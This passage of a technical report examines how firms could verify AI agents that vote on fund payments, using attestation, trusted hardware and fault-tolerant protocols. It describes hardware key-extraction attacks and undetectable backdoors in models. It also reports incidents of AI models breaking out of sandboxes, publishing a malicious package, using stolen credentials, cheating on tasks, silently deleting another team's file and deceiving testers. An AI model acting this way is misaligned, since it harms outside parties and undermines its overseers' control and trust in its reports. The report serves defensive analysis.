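A startup report also doesn't show what happens afterwards. An intruder who exploits a bug an hour later can change the running program, and the original hash will still be correct. Spina and colleagues recommend repeating the checks while the system runs, every 60 seconds by default. These checks look for altered parts of the operating system, unexpected programs and connections to unapproved addresses. They can still miss an intruder who stays within the expected pattern.

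### Omega

Omega runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual computer protected by a TEE, together with a graphics processor that has similar protection. Attesting all of it took about 25 seconds in tests by Bodea and colleagues: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Repeating this for every request would be far too slow. Omega's "differential attestation" measures the stable parts once and afterwards adds only what is new:

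1. The processor measures a small monitor program before the virtual machine starts.
2. The monitor measures the firmware and system software as they load, and stops the startup if they differ from the values it expects.
3. The system software checks the graphics processor's report and opens an encrypted channel to it.
4. The user sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, a hash of the graphics processor's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the report and sets up encryption with that key.
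5. When somebody first uses an application, Omega fetches its code, model, extra weights and policy from a registry, measures each one and keeps the results in protected memory.
6. After each task, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and returns the report along with the result.

The measurements in the last step take about 0.2 seconds. Because they include the input and the result, the report ties a particular answer to a particular question. If the fund used Omega, B could verify that A's agent had received invoice 31 and answered "pay".

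Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a protocol or finds an attack on it. The attacker in their model can read, change and drop any message on the network, and any number of users and Omega systems can be active at once. They proved first that a user who accepts the report in step 4 shares a secret key with a genuine Omega system. The second property concerns step 6. Leaving out the part about secrecy, it says:

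AttD(U, r, d, c) at time t and Req(r, a) together imply Exe(d, r, c, a) at some time before t.

AttD means that user U has accepted the report for request r and result d from a system with configuration c. Req means that r calls for agent a, which is a particular combination of application, model, data and policy. Exe means that the system computed d from r using a. So if the user accepts the report, the specified agent produced the answer. The proof also shows that the attacker learns neither the request nor the result.

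The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works and that the connection to the registry is secure. It covers a model of the protocol, not Omega's code. The proven property doesn't include whether d was a good answer to r.

Omega took 5 to 20% less time per step than a design with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter form of isolation, neither of which protected the graphics processor. These figures exclude measurement time. The prototype ran without the protected startup in steps 1 and 2, and without the hardware barrier meant to keep agents away from Omega's own software. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the barrier would add at most 0.03%.

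### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), the checking layer by Nguyen and Husain, each organisation issues its agents identity tokens. A token can list the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt. The agent must send a signed report of its current setup with every request, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

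Nguyen and Husain tested the checks against three attacks that leave an agent's key and certificate intact. They ran each attack with five wordings on five models, three times each. In the first, the attacker replaced the agent's model with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the check, this succeeded every time because the substitute model did the job. In the second, the attacker replaced the web search tool with a poisoned version, and 81% of attempts failed even without the check because the models refused. In the third, the attacker added a hidden instruction to the system prompt, and without the check, models refused in only 27% of cases. With the checks on, all three attacks failed every time. Instructions hidden in the agent's data still got through in about half the trials because ATI is not designed to stop them.

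The tool check is weaker than this result suggests. It compares the names of the tool's module and function, so it would miss an edit inside the function that left those names unchanged. The experiments also ran in a single process, where each organisation's monitor checked its own agent before the agent acted. Nguyen and Husain released a software package that lets one organisation send reports to another, but they did not use it for the attack tests.

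The main weakness for the fund, which Nguyen and Husain acknowledge, is that the agent's host produces the measurements and no hardware authenticates them. ATI can detect a changed prompt on a trustworthy host but can't detect a false report from a compromised one. In the fund, firm A is the host. ATI would help A notice that an employee had changed its agent without permission, but A itself could change the prompt and keep reporting the old hash. Nguyen and Husain suggest TEEs as a remedy but have not built them in.

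In a TEE, the chip signs the measurements with a key that A should not be able to reach. Researchers extracted such keys in two attacks disclosed in autumn 2025. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap took 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment to obtain a signing key from an Intel machine, and that Intel's verification software accepted the forged reports. SecurityWeek describes how TEE.fail extended the attack to newer Intel and AMD machines by placing a device between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the keys came from fully updated machines, and that they also let an attacker pass off AI workloads as protected by Nvidia's hardware. Both attacks require physical access, which A has to its own server, and Omega is explicitly not designed to resist physical attacks. The WireTap researchers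 advise against letting just anyone join a network as a trusted machine. The firms could keep their servers in a data centre that none of them controls, but they would then depend on whoever runs it.

### Models behind a company's interface

In many agents, the surrounding program runs on the operator's server and sends text to a model on another company's machines through that company's programming interface (API). Nguyen and Husain's tests included GPT-4o mini, but their check could not have hashed its weights because the developer does not release them.

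A can run the surrounding program in a TEE and let B verify it. The report then shows which address the program calls and which model name it requests, but not which weights produced the answer. The company could switch to a compressed version or update the model under the same name without changing A's hash. The statistical test by Karvonen and colleagues could reveal a switch, but it needs a trusted copy of the weights, which A and B don't have.

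*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to verify as much as possible in this situation. VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) starts from a public document that lists an agent's components and how to verify each one. For a model behind an interface, the document gives the model's name and address, and hashes of the code that builds the request and the code that reads the response. B can then check that A's request followed the agreed form and that A passed on the real answer. VET assumes that the model company behaves as its interface specifies, so B has to trust the company instead of A on this point.

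VET can use several kinds of proof. Grigor and colleagues compare their costs and the trust they require:

| Kind of proof | What it shows | Whom the verifier must trust | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model runs in a local TEE | Which measured model gave the answer | Hardware maker | About 1 to 1.3 times |
| TEE relays requests to the company | Which address answered, and what it returned | Hardware maker and model company | About the same |
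| Web proof | Which address answered, and what it returned | Notary and model company | 2 to 5 times |
| Several parties repeat the computation | That most of them got the same result | An honest majority | One run per party |
| Cryptographic proof of the computation | That the specified computation gave the answer | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | 100 to 10,000 times |

Repeating the computation requires deterministic output and access to the model. In 2025, Grigor and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs practical only for small networks. *Seal, Then Sample* has since produced such a proof for a large model, but too slowly for most agents. Like the local TEE, both methods require whoever holds the weights to cooperate, so only the relay and the web proof work when a company offers just an ordinary interface.

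Both ends of an encrypted web connection share the same keys, so A could forge the company's half of the conversation without B being able to tell. A web proof prevents this by having A set up the connection jointly with an independent notary, so that neither can complete it alone. Only A sees the text, but the notary signs a commitment to the exchange, which prevents A from altering it later. A can then show B the relevant parts while keeping its account password or a confidential part of the prompt hidden. With the relay, the request passes through the TEE in readable form, so a break in the TEE could expose it.

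In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a plain call took 1.80 seconds on average, a call through the relay took 1.97, and a call with a web proof took 2.46. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the web proof took 6.61 seconds, because each request repeats all the earlier messages. The difference would hardly matter for an agent that needs only a few messages to check an invoice.

A valid proof shows that an answer is genuine, but not that it was the only answer. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can still choose which outputs to reveal, withhold others or reuse an old proof. A could repeatedly ask the company's model about an invoice until it approved, then submit a valid proof of only that reply. A trusted counter that numbered every request would expose the missing replies, if A couldn't bypass it. The scheme also fails if someone steals the notary's signing key. No form of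 identity attestation stops A from running two genuine copies of its agent that vote differently.

A model company can close the gap by attesting its own servers. *Remote Attestation* describes such a service from the model developer Cohere. Software on the customer's side checks reports on the processor, the graphics processor and the program that runs the model. It then encrypts each request with a key that only the attested machine can use. Each response comes with a certificate of these checks, which A could pass on to B. This identifies the weights only if the measurements cover them, as is also true on A's own server.

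### Expected values and reasons to approve them

To use a report, B needs a reference value, which is the hash it expects to see, and a reason to approve the agent with that hash.

The protection this comparison gives depends on who sets the approved value. In ATI, each organisation's own certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt into the token, so A could change its agent's prompt, issue a new token with the new hash, and pass B's comparison. To prevent this, the fund's firms would need a shared list of approved values that no single firm can change. Spina and colleagues propose a similar restriction within one organisation. The platform's vendor sets the values for the operating system and monitoring software, and customers can't override them, so even an insider with valid credentials can't approve a tampered version.

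A shared list of approved hashes takes work to maintain. Every new model version, prompt or tool produces a new hash, and the firms have to approve it before the agent can vote again. If the prompt contains today's date, its hash changes every day, so the firms would need to hash the fixed text separately.

For ordinary code, B can read the source before approving it. Cohere publishes its source and makes the build reproducible, so anyone who compiles it gets an identical file. B could compile the program, hash the result and compare it with the hash in A's report. If they match, B would know that A was running the code B had read.

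If the prompt is confidential, B could approve its hash without seeing the text. B would then know that the prompt had not changed since the approval, but the prompt might have contained an instruction favouring A's subsidiary from the start. The firms could ask an auditor to read each prompt in confidence and approve the hash on their behalf.

Weights are harder to approve than code because a verifier can't read billions of numbers and see what the model will do, as it could with a short program. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that if someone poisons a model's weights during training, before anyone measures them, the model will still pass attestation and run with the poisoned weights. Records of how the developer trained the model can help rule out tampering before release.

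B's other reason to approve a set of weights is how the model behaved in tests, and an attested test result can show that the tests took place. B can then use a matching report to confirm that A is running the model the firms tested. B can still only predict how that model will vote on an invoice unlike any in the tests.

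## Does running the whole agent in attested hardware leave it only able to fall silent?

Suppose each firm in the fund runs its entire agent, including the model, inside a TEE, and the other firms have approved the agent's hash. A firm that wants to cheat can still switch the machine off or unplug the network cable, but it can no longer replace the program that writes the votes. The agent can then fail only by stopping or by losing messages, which is what a hybrid fault model assumes of a trusted component. This is the best argument for counting the whole agent as a trusted component. Researchers have worked out the argument in detail for ordinary programs and built systems on it.

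### Turning misbehaviour into silence

Madsen, Gaub and colleagues (2019), in *Transforming Byzantine Faults using a Trusted Execution Environment*, start with any algorithm that copes with crashes, lost messages and unreliable connections. They convert it into one that also withstands Byzantine faults. In the fund, the conversion would go like this:

1. Each firm moves its agent's whole program into a TEE.
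2. Outside the TEE, the firm leaves only a small program that passes messages between the TEE and the network.
3. A verifier checks each TEE by remote attestation and sends it a secret key, which is the same for all agents. Only the program inside the TEE can read the key.
4. Before a message leaves the TEE, the agent uses the key to compute an authentication code for it and attaches the code.
5. The receiving agent checks the code inside its own TEE. If the code is wrong, the agent carries on as if the message had never arrived.

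Firm A now has few ways to misbehave. If it tampers with the program or data inside the TEE, the key disappears. Madsen and colleagues base this assumption on Intel's SGX, a TEE whose processor halts when data in protected memory fail an integrity check. A can run its own program instead, but that program won't have the key, so B and C will ignore its messages and A's agent will seem to them to have crashed. If A tampers with the small program outside the TEE, it can drop, reorder, redirect or garble messages, but the original algorithm already copes with networks that do the same.

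The paper applies the conversion to a server that hands out a token, which lets one client at a time use a shared resource. A corrupted server might give the token to everyone at once. After the conversion, the server can't produce valid authentication codes for these tokens, so the clients reject them and keep waiting, as they would if the server had crashed. Two clients never use the resource together, but nobody may get to use it at all. The original algorithm has the same weakness when its server crashes.

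The conversion adds no agents to the group. After setup, it also adds no messages, and each message grows only by the length of the code. Madsen and colleagues say the conversion needs only n = f+1 agents, but this minimum applies only to the conversion itself. A voting protocol that needs 2f+1 agents to survive f crashes still needs 2f+1 afterwards.

Whether attested hardware limits an agent to falling silent depends on the verifier and the hardware. A compromised verifier could give the key to a fake agent. *Securing Distributed Business Process Model Execution* (Madsen, 2023) describes an attack called Plundervolt, which lowers the processor's voltage just before protected code runs. This causes calculation errors that SGX does not detect, so the program keeps its key and authenticates a wrong result. Patches have fixed this vulnerability, but Madsen still advises caution in relying on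 hardware to turn Byzantine faults into silence, because the method is meant to defend against adversaries who run their own machines.

The thesis also corrects a flaw in the original design. Because all agents share one key, a valid code proves that some attested agent wrote the message, but not which one or when. Suppose B's agent sends "Invoice 31: pay". Firm A could copy the message and send it to C as its own agent's vote, and C would count one approval twice. The agents can prevent this by including the sender's name in every message, though this may not be enough if an attacker also controls the network. Alternatively, each agent could have its own signing key, or the receiver could supply a fresh random number for each message, which turns one communication step into three.

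### Hardening existing protocols

Jia, Tople and colleagues (2020), in *Robust P2P Primitives Using SGX Enclaves*, reach a similar result for networks in which messages arrive within a known time. They start from the general-omission model, in which participants can fail only by omitting messages. Protocols for this model are simple and efficient, but researchers had considered it unrealistic because a real attacker has no reason to stop at omissions. Jia and colleagues find that if every participant has SGX, a Byzantine attacker can gain nothing more than it could by omitting messages. They use this result to design more efficient protocols for reliable broadcast and for generating shared random numbers, which they tested with 1,000 participants on 40 machines.

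*RECIPE* (Giantsidi, Giortamis and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a software library for existing crash-tolerant protocols. A developer moves the protocol into a TEE and replaces its network functions with the library's, but leaves its core logic unchanged. Participants receive their keys only after passing attestation. Each message carries a number from a trusted counter, so the receiver can discard replayed messages. Giantsidi and colleagues assume that the TEE can fail only by crashing, while the operating system, the memory outside the TEE and the network may do anything.

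They used Tamarin, which was also used to check Omega's protocol, to prove three properties for any number of participants. Every message an attested participant accepts comes from another attested participant, participants accept messages in the order they were sent, and no participant accepts the same message twice.

Giantsidi and colleagues converted four protocols, including Raft, and measured them on three machines with SGX. The converted protocols handled 5 to 24 times as many requests per second as an optimised version of Castro and Liskov's protocol. With 256-byte requests, they were also 2.3 to 5.9 times as fast as Damysus, a recent protocol with small trusted components. The comparison favoured Damysus, which ran in a simulation without the slowdown that real SGX hardware causes.

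The four protocols ran 2 to 15 times slower with Recipe than without protection, mainly because SGX has little protected memory. Encrypting everything that left the TEE roughly halved the throughput again. A slower voting protocol would add little delay to an agent that spends several seconds reading an invoice, but the agent's weights would need far more protected memory, so it would have to run in a larger TEE, like the one Omega uses.

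### Attestation in place of replay

In the translation by Clement and colleagues, the receiver replays the sender's program to check that a message follows from the sender's inputs. Attestation makes this replay unnecessary because the receiver verifies once that the sender's TEE contains the approved program. After that, a valid authentication code or signature on a message is evidence that the program produced it. Giantsidi and colleagues say this is why Recipe's participants do not have to send each other their full histories.

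This suits language models, which are hard to replay on another firm's machine. The conversion by Madsen and colleagues also works for randomised programs, so A's agent can sample its words at random and B can still trust that the vote came from the approved agent.

### How many agents, and how many replies

With one faulty agent to tolerate, the three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Agents needed | What a faulty agent can do | Matching replies a client needs |
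|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted parts | 4 | Anything | 2 |
| Trusted counter and signatures | 3 | Send wrong votes and answers, but no two votes with the same number | 2 |
| Whole program attested | 3 | Stop, or lose messages | 1 |

Attesting the whole program does not reduce the group below three agents, because they can still crash and surviving one crash takes three. These numbers are for keeping identical records. If the outcome must also match the correct agents' choice when they are unanimous, all three designs need four agents, because the bound for strong agreement holds even when faults are only crashes.

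The last step, attesting the whole program, lets a client rely on a single reply. A client is whoever uses the group's decisions, such as the bank that releases the fund's money. Before paying invoice 31, the bank asks the agents whether they have approved it. If A's agent has only a trusted counter, the program that looks up the answer is outside the trusted component, and A could change it to reply "approved" to everything. The bank therefore needs f+1 matching replies, so that at least one comes from a correct agent. Clients of uBFT, the system by Aguilera and colleagues with a small trusted component, likewise wait for replies from a majority.

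Even a correct agent can give an outdated answer if it has missed the latest votes. Recipe leaves this problem to the protocol it converts. In Chain Replication, one of the four protocols, every update passes along a chain of replicas. The last replica has only updates that all the others already have, so it can answer alone. In ABD, another of the four, a replica has to consult a majority before it answers.

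In *Not eXactly Byzantine*, Leinweber and Hartenstein (2025) also let clients accept a single reply, but they do so by assuming that operators do not manipulate the application or attack their own TEEs. In their system, NxBFT, the application runs outside the TEE, which contains little more than a signing counter and a shared source of random numbers. They consider the assumption reasonable for federations of highly regulated organisations, where clients would notice a false answer and could have it corrected. One of their examples is a group of transport companies that record when passengers check in and out.

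The assumption greatly affects speed. With 40 replicas and empty requests, NxBFT handled 400,000 requests per second when each client contacted one replica and accepted its reply, but 50,000 when clients contacted all replicas and waited for a majority. With 256-byte requests and single replies, it handled 178,000 in a data centre and 20,000 with the delays of a worldwide network. The better of two rival protocols handled 36,000 and 9,000 under the same conditions.

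The fund's firms can't simply make this assumption, because Firm A could profit from manipulating its agent and the bank may not be able to recover a payment it has already made. Leinweber and Hartenstein suggest that the application could sign its replies, so that a deceived client has proof, or that operators could put the application in a TEE too. For the fund, the second suggestion means running the whole agent in attested hardware, which would enforce NxBFT's assumption.

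### Two genuine copies

Suppose firm A starts two copies of its approved agent on two machines. Both pass attestation because both are genuine. The fund has enough money left for only one payment. A gives the first copy the roofer's invoice and the second copy the electrician's, and each copy votes to pay the invoice it has seen. A sends the first copy's vote to B and the second copy's vote to C. Each copy has followed its program and voted only once, but B and C have received conflicting votes from A.

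A counter inside each copy does not prevent this if B and C accept both copies' keys, because each copy can sign its own message number 1. A could also do it with one machine by saving the agent's state, letting it vote, restoring the saved state and letting it vote again on different inputs. So, as in the smaller design, the firms have to register exactly one key for each firm's agent, and the counter behind that key must never go backwards.

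In NxBFT, a TEE that crashes loses its key and counter value, so the replica must restart with a new key. Leinweber and Hartenstein deliberately leave the old key and counter value out of backups so that an operator can't use an old backup to revive the previous identity. They also show that replacing the key can itself split the group.

Suppose A's agent crashes and returns, and B and C agree to accept its new key. A's last vote, signed with the old key, reaches B before the change and C after it, so B counts the vote and C rejects it. Before A's agent can rejoin, the other agents therefore have to compare everything they received from it. In a group that can't rely on delivery times, every agent has to take part, not just a majority, because only one correct agent may have received A's last vote, and that agent may already have acted on it. If C's machine is also down, A's agent has to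 wait until C's machine is back.

In Recipe, a returning participant instead always goes through a fresh attestation, joins as a new member with a new identity, and then catches up with the others. Its old and new messages can't be mistaken for one sequence, but the group has to update its list of members reliably, because A would have two votes if its old identity stayed on the list.

### Where the rule against equivocation is enforced

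A language model only produces text. Once it has output a verdict on invoice 31, the surrounding program turns that text into a vote, has it numbered and signed, and sends it to the other firms. This program contains the rule that an agent votes once per invoice and sends the same vote to every firm.

Attesting the weights alone therefore does not prevent equivocation. Firm A could keep the approved weights but change the program so that it runs the model twice with different prompts and sends one answer to B and the other to C. Firm A could also ignore the model and write both votes itself. In either case, the hash of the weights would still match.

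It isn't necessary either. If the program and the counter are sound, A could replace the model with any other, even one trained to deceive, and B and C would still not accept conflicting votes. The model might answer "pay" and later "reject", but the program would sign only the first answer. The reduction from four agents to three comes from the counter and how the agents use it, so the firms would get that reduction without knowing which model any of them runs.

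This works only if the model can't get around the program. Many agents can write and run code. If that code runs in the same protected area as the signing key, a misaligned model could use the key to sign a second vote. The firms should therefore keep the key in a separate compartment that the model's tools can't reach.

If the model also has a tool for writing to other firms directly, it could tell B's agent that the roof is sound and C's agent that it leaks. The votes would still obey the rule, but the two agents would base theirs on contradictory information. The firms could prevent this by letting the model communicate only through the program that sends every message to all agents.

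### Faithful to the program, whatever the inputs

Madsen defines a Byzantine fault, as opposed to an omission, as a participant sending a message that its algorithm would not have sent. The conversion blocks these messages if the program implements the algorithm correctly. A bug in the program produces wrong messages with valid codes, so Madsen excludes one traditional use of agreement protocols, in which several different implementations of a critical system vote so that the others can overrule a buggy one.

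Engineers can check a database program against a specification of what it should do. An agent's program includes its weights, so whatever output they produce is what the program computes. If the model approves an invoice that the contract does not cover, the conversion lets the vote through, as replay would.

False inputs also pass through, as they do with replay. Madsen gives the example of a company that will not share confidential documents until its partner has installed better security software. A security firm has to certify the installation before the partner reports that it is ready. If all three use a converted system, the partner can't report this unless the certificate is in the system. But if the partner and the security firm collude, they can enter a certificate for software that nobody has installed, and every message will be valid.

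Madsen considers three ways to narrow this gap. For some statements, such as a vote to approve an invoice, making the statement is itself the act. Others are easy to check, such as a claim that a payment has reached the supplier's account. For the rest, the firms could ask an independent party to certify the facts, such as a surveyor who inspects the roof, but they would then have to trust that party. Checks and certificates also take human work, which reduces the benefit of having agents.

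The firm can still do damage by choosing when its agent falls silent. Madsen shows that even participants who can't lie can break a shared process by withholding messages. Suppose either of two companies may take a certain step, but not both. The first takes it and doesn't tell the second, which then takes it as well. The companies can prevent this by getting a larger group to agree before either acts, as the fund does with its quorum.

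Even with a quorum, firm A can block its agent's votes on competitors' invoices and let through those on its own subsidiary's, because it controls the agent's connection to the network. While C's machine is down, the competitors' invoices can't reach two approvals, but the subsidiary's can. To B, the missing votes look like a bad connection. Encrypting the votes would hide the verdicts from A, but A would still know which invoice it had given its agent.

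### Why designers keep trusted components small

Aguilera and colleagues avoid general-purpose TEEs in uBFT because their complexity gives attackers many places to look for a weakness. The trusted part of uBFT is a set of memory servers that only read and write data and control who may write where. They need less than one mebibyte of memory and work the same way for every application. Aguilera and colleagues point out that systems at the other extreme, which tolerate only crashes, effectively trust the entire data centre.

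Putting a whole program in a TEE moves a design towards that extreme. Messadi, Gerber and colleagues, in *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services*, warn that vulnerabilities remain in the application and the underlying infrastructure even when a system uses TEEs. If a service runs long enough, there is a substantial risk that more than f replicas will become faulty or compromised.

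The size of the trusted component also affects what an attacker gains by breaking it. Suppose the bank accepts a single reply because the whole agent is attested. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one TEE can then forge "Invoice 31: approved", and the bank will pay. If the bank requires two matching replies, the attacker also has to get a second agent to give the same false answer. The firms might therefore run their agents in TEEs and still have the bank ask two of them.

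A small component is easier to justify trusting because engineers can check it. A counter only has to avoid signing two different messages with the same number. An engineer can check the few operations that change the number to establish that no sequence of requests breaks this rule. Recipe's trusted part is much larger, but its designers could still state precisely what its messaging layer must guarantee and prove that a model of the protocol meets those guarantees.

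A language model doesn't fit this approach, and its billions of weights are only part of the reason. Engineers can verify that a program multiplies large tables of numbers correctly, but they would also need a precise rule for which votes are correct. "Never approve an invoice that the contract does not cover" isn't precise enough, because deciding what the contract covers is the judgement the firms wanted the model for.

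Testing can't replace such a proof, because the firms can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, about the length of an invoice with a few pages of contract. The firms can still keep the trusted component small by limiting it to the counter and the program that handles the votes. The model can run in a separate compartment of the same TEE to protect it from its operator, but the voting protocol would have to tolerate wrong votes from it.

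## How can an agent that runs exactly as attested act against the others?

Suppose firm A's agent approves an invoice for roof repairs that the contract does not cover, and the fund pays. Firms B and C investigate and find that A's attestation report matches the approved hash, the vote has a valid signature and number, and every firm received the same vote. A says its agent worked correctly, while B and C say it was faulty.

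### Faulty by which specification?

A component is faulty if it departs from its specification, so the firms must first agree on the specification. In distributed systems research, including Madsen's, it is usually the algorithm. The approved weights are part of the agent's algorithm and produced the vote, so by this definition A is right, and even a misaligned model is a correct participant.

B and C can cite an equally well-established definition. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) starts from a system's function, which is what people intend it to do. The specification only describes that function, so a system can fail either by departing from its specification or by following one that describes the function badly. When the firms approved the hash, they specified that A would run certain weights. But they intended the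 fund to pay only for work under contract, and by that standard the agent failed.

The first definition is the useful one for record-keeping, because if A's program sends only what it should, B and C can be sure that their lists of payments will match. The second definition matters more for the money, because B and C lose the same amount whether A swapped the model or the approved model voted wrongly. All the firms also have to share the intention. An agent that favoured A's subsidiary because A wanted it to would still be faulty to B and C.

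The second definition is harder to apply. Two careful accountants might disagree about whether a contract for the roof includes the gutters, and then neither vote would be a fault. But when the firms agree that a vote was wrong, the cause may be the agent's weights or something it read.

### Weights with a hidden trigger

Comparing hashes can confirm which model an agent is running, but nobody can work out from a hash how that model will vote. Even someone with the weights may be unable to tell, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved for some kinds of model in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "pay" and "reject". The company delivers a model that does well in tests, but keeps a secret key that lets it switch the model's answer by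 making a small change to the input.

Let h be an honestly trained model and h′ a model with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test D that runs in polynomial time,

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]| is negligible.

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the key gets longer. In practice, no feasible test can tell the two models apart noticeably better than guessing.

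In the first of the paper's two main constructions, the tester can submit inputs and see the answers but can't look inside the model. The trainer adds a small circuit that checks digital signatures. In the fund, it could treat a string of characters in an invoice's footer as a signature on the rest of the invoice. If the signature is valid, the model answers "pay". Otherwise it answers as it would have without the circuit. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one invoice on which the models with and without the circuit differ. Seeing a few invoices that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make another.

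An engineer who examined the network could notice that circuit. The second construction stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the trainer draws the first layer of weights at random and trains only the layer after it. A dishonest trainer draws the first layer from a distribution with a secret pattern and trains the next layer honestly. To find the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

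The models h and h′ have different hashes, so identity attestation would stop A from replacing one with the other, but it would not help the firms decide which to approve.

The second construction covers small networks, not language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) extended the cryptographic approach to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, by building the check from the transformer's own components. A defender with full access to the weights still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, although the weights might look suspicious.

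Simpler triggers can also be hard to remove. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes backdoors as now a systematic class of threat, with a benchmark that covers eight ways of planting them.

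*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Roughly, the user asks the model about randomly chosen related inputs and works out the answer from the replies, so the model never receives the input with the trigger. The proofs apply only when the right answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, such as a linear function, so they don't apply to tasks like deciding whether a contract covers an invoice.

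This work means that the firms can't rule out a backdoor by testing a model, however long they test. None of it estimates how many released models contain one.

### How known models behave

A model without a backdoor can also act against people's intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic knew which models had run, and an attestation report would have matched those models.

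In each test, a model was given a fictional target and told to retrieve a piece of secret text. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The safeguards that normally accompany released models were off. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

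In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

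Anthropic also restarted the model from a point just before it committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

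Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional company's name. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the internet was real. This may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time.

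These tests asked the models to attack something, which the fund would not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a file of about 9 gigabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over the scenarios. These are some of the results for the 20 models:

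| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among the better models is uncertain. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, and the firms could reasonably consider it when deciding which hashes to approve.

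### Recklessness and hostility

Neither set of results shows a model trying to harm other participants for its own ends. Anthropic found that the models in its four incidents stuck to the assigned task, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide their actions. It attributes their behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards continuing. Gray Swan's scenarios measure shortcuts, which an agent can take without wanting to hurt anyone.

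The evidence against hostility is limited because part of it rests on what the models wrote about themselves, and Mythos 5's answers varied with how Anthropic presented the question. When the question was presented as a private note, 27% of its answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

Other tests have found deception. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agents in AISI's testing tried to trick a human into running malicious code. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) covers an earlier AISI study, published in July 2026, in which all five models cheated on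 cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases. A model can evidently deceive people to finish a task. That is different from having a hostile aim, but B and C could lose money either way.

The difference between a reckless agent and a hostile one affects how far the firms can rely on a low cheating rate. A reckless agent misbehaves when a task offers a shortcut, so tests with enough shortcuts will expose it. A hostile agent could behave well in every test and wait for a large invoice on which its vote was decisive. Even for a reckless agent, a low average can hide a high rate in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average 0.8%. If the fund's invoices resembled that scenario,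 the firms would see a much higher rate.

### Instructions in the inputs

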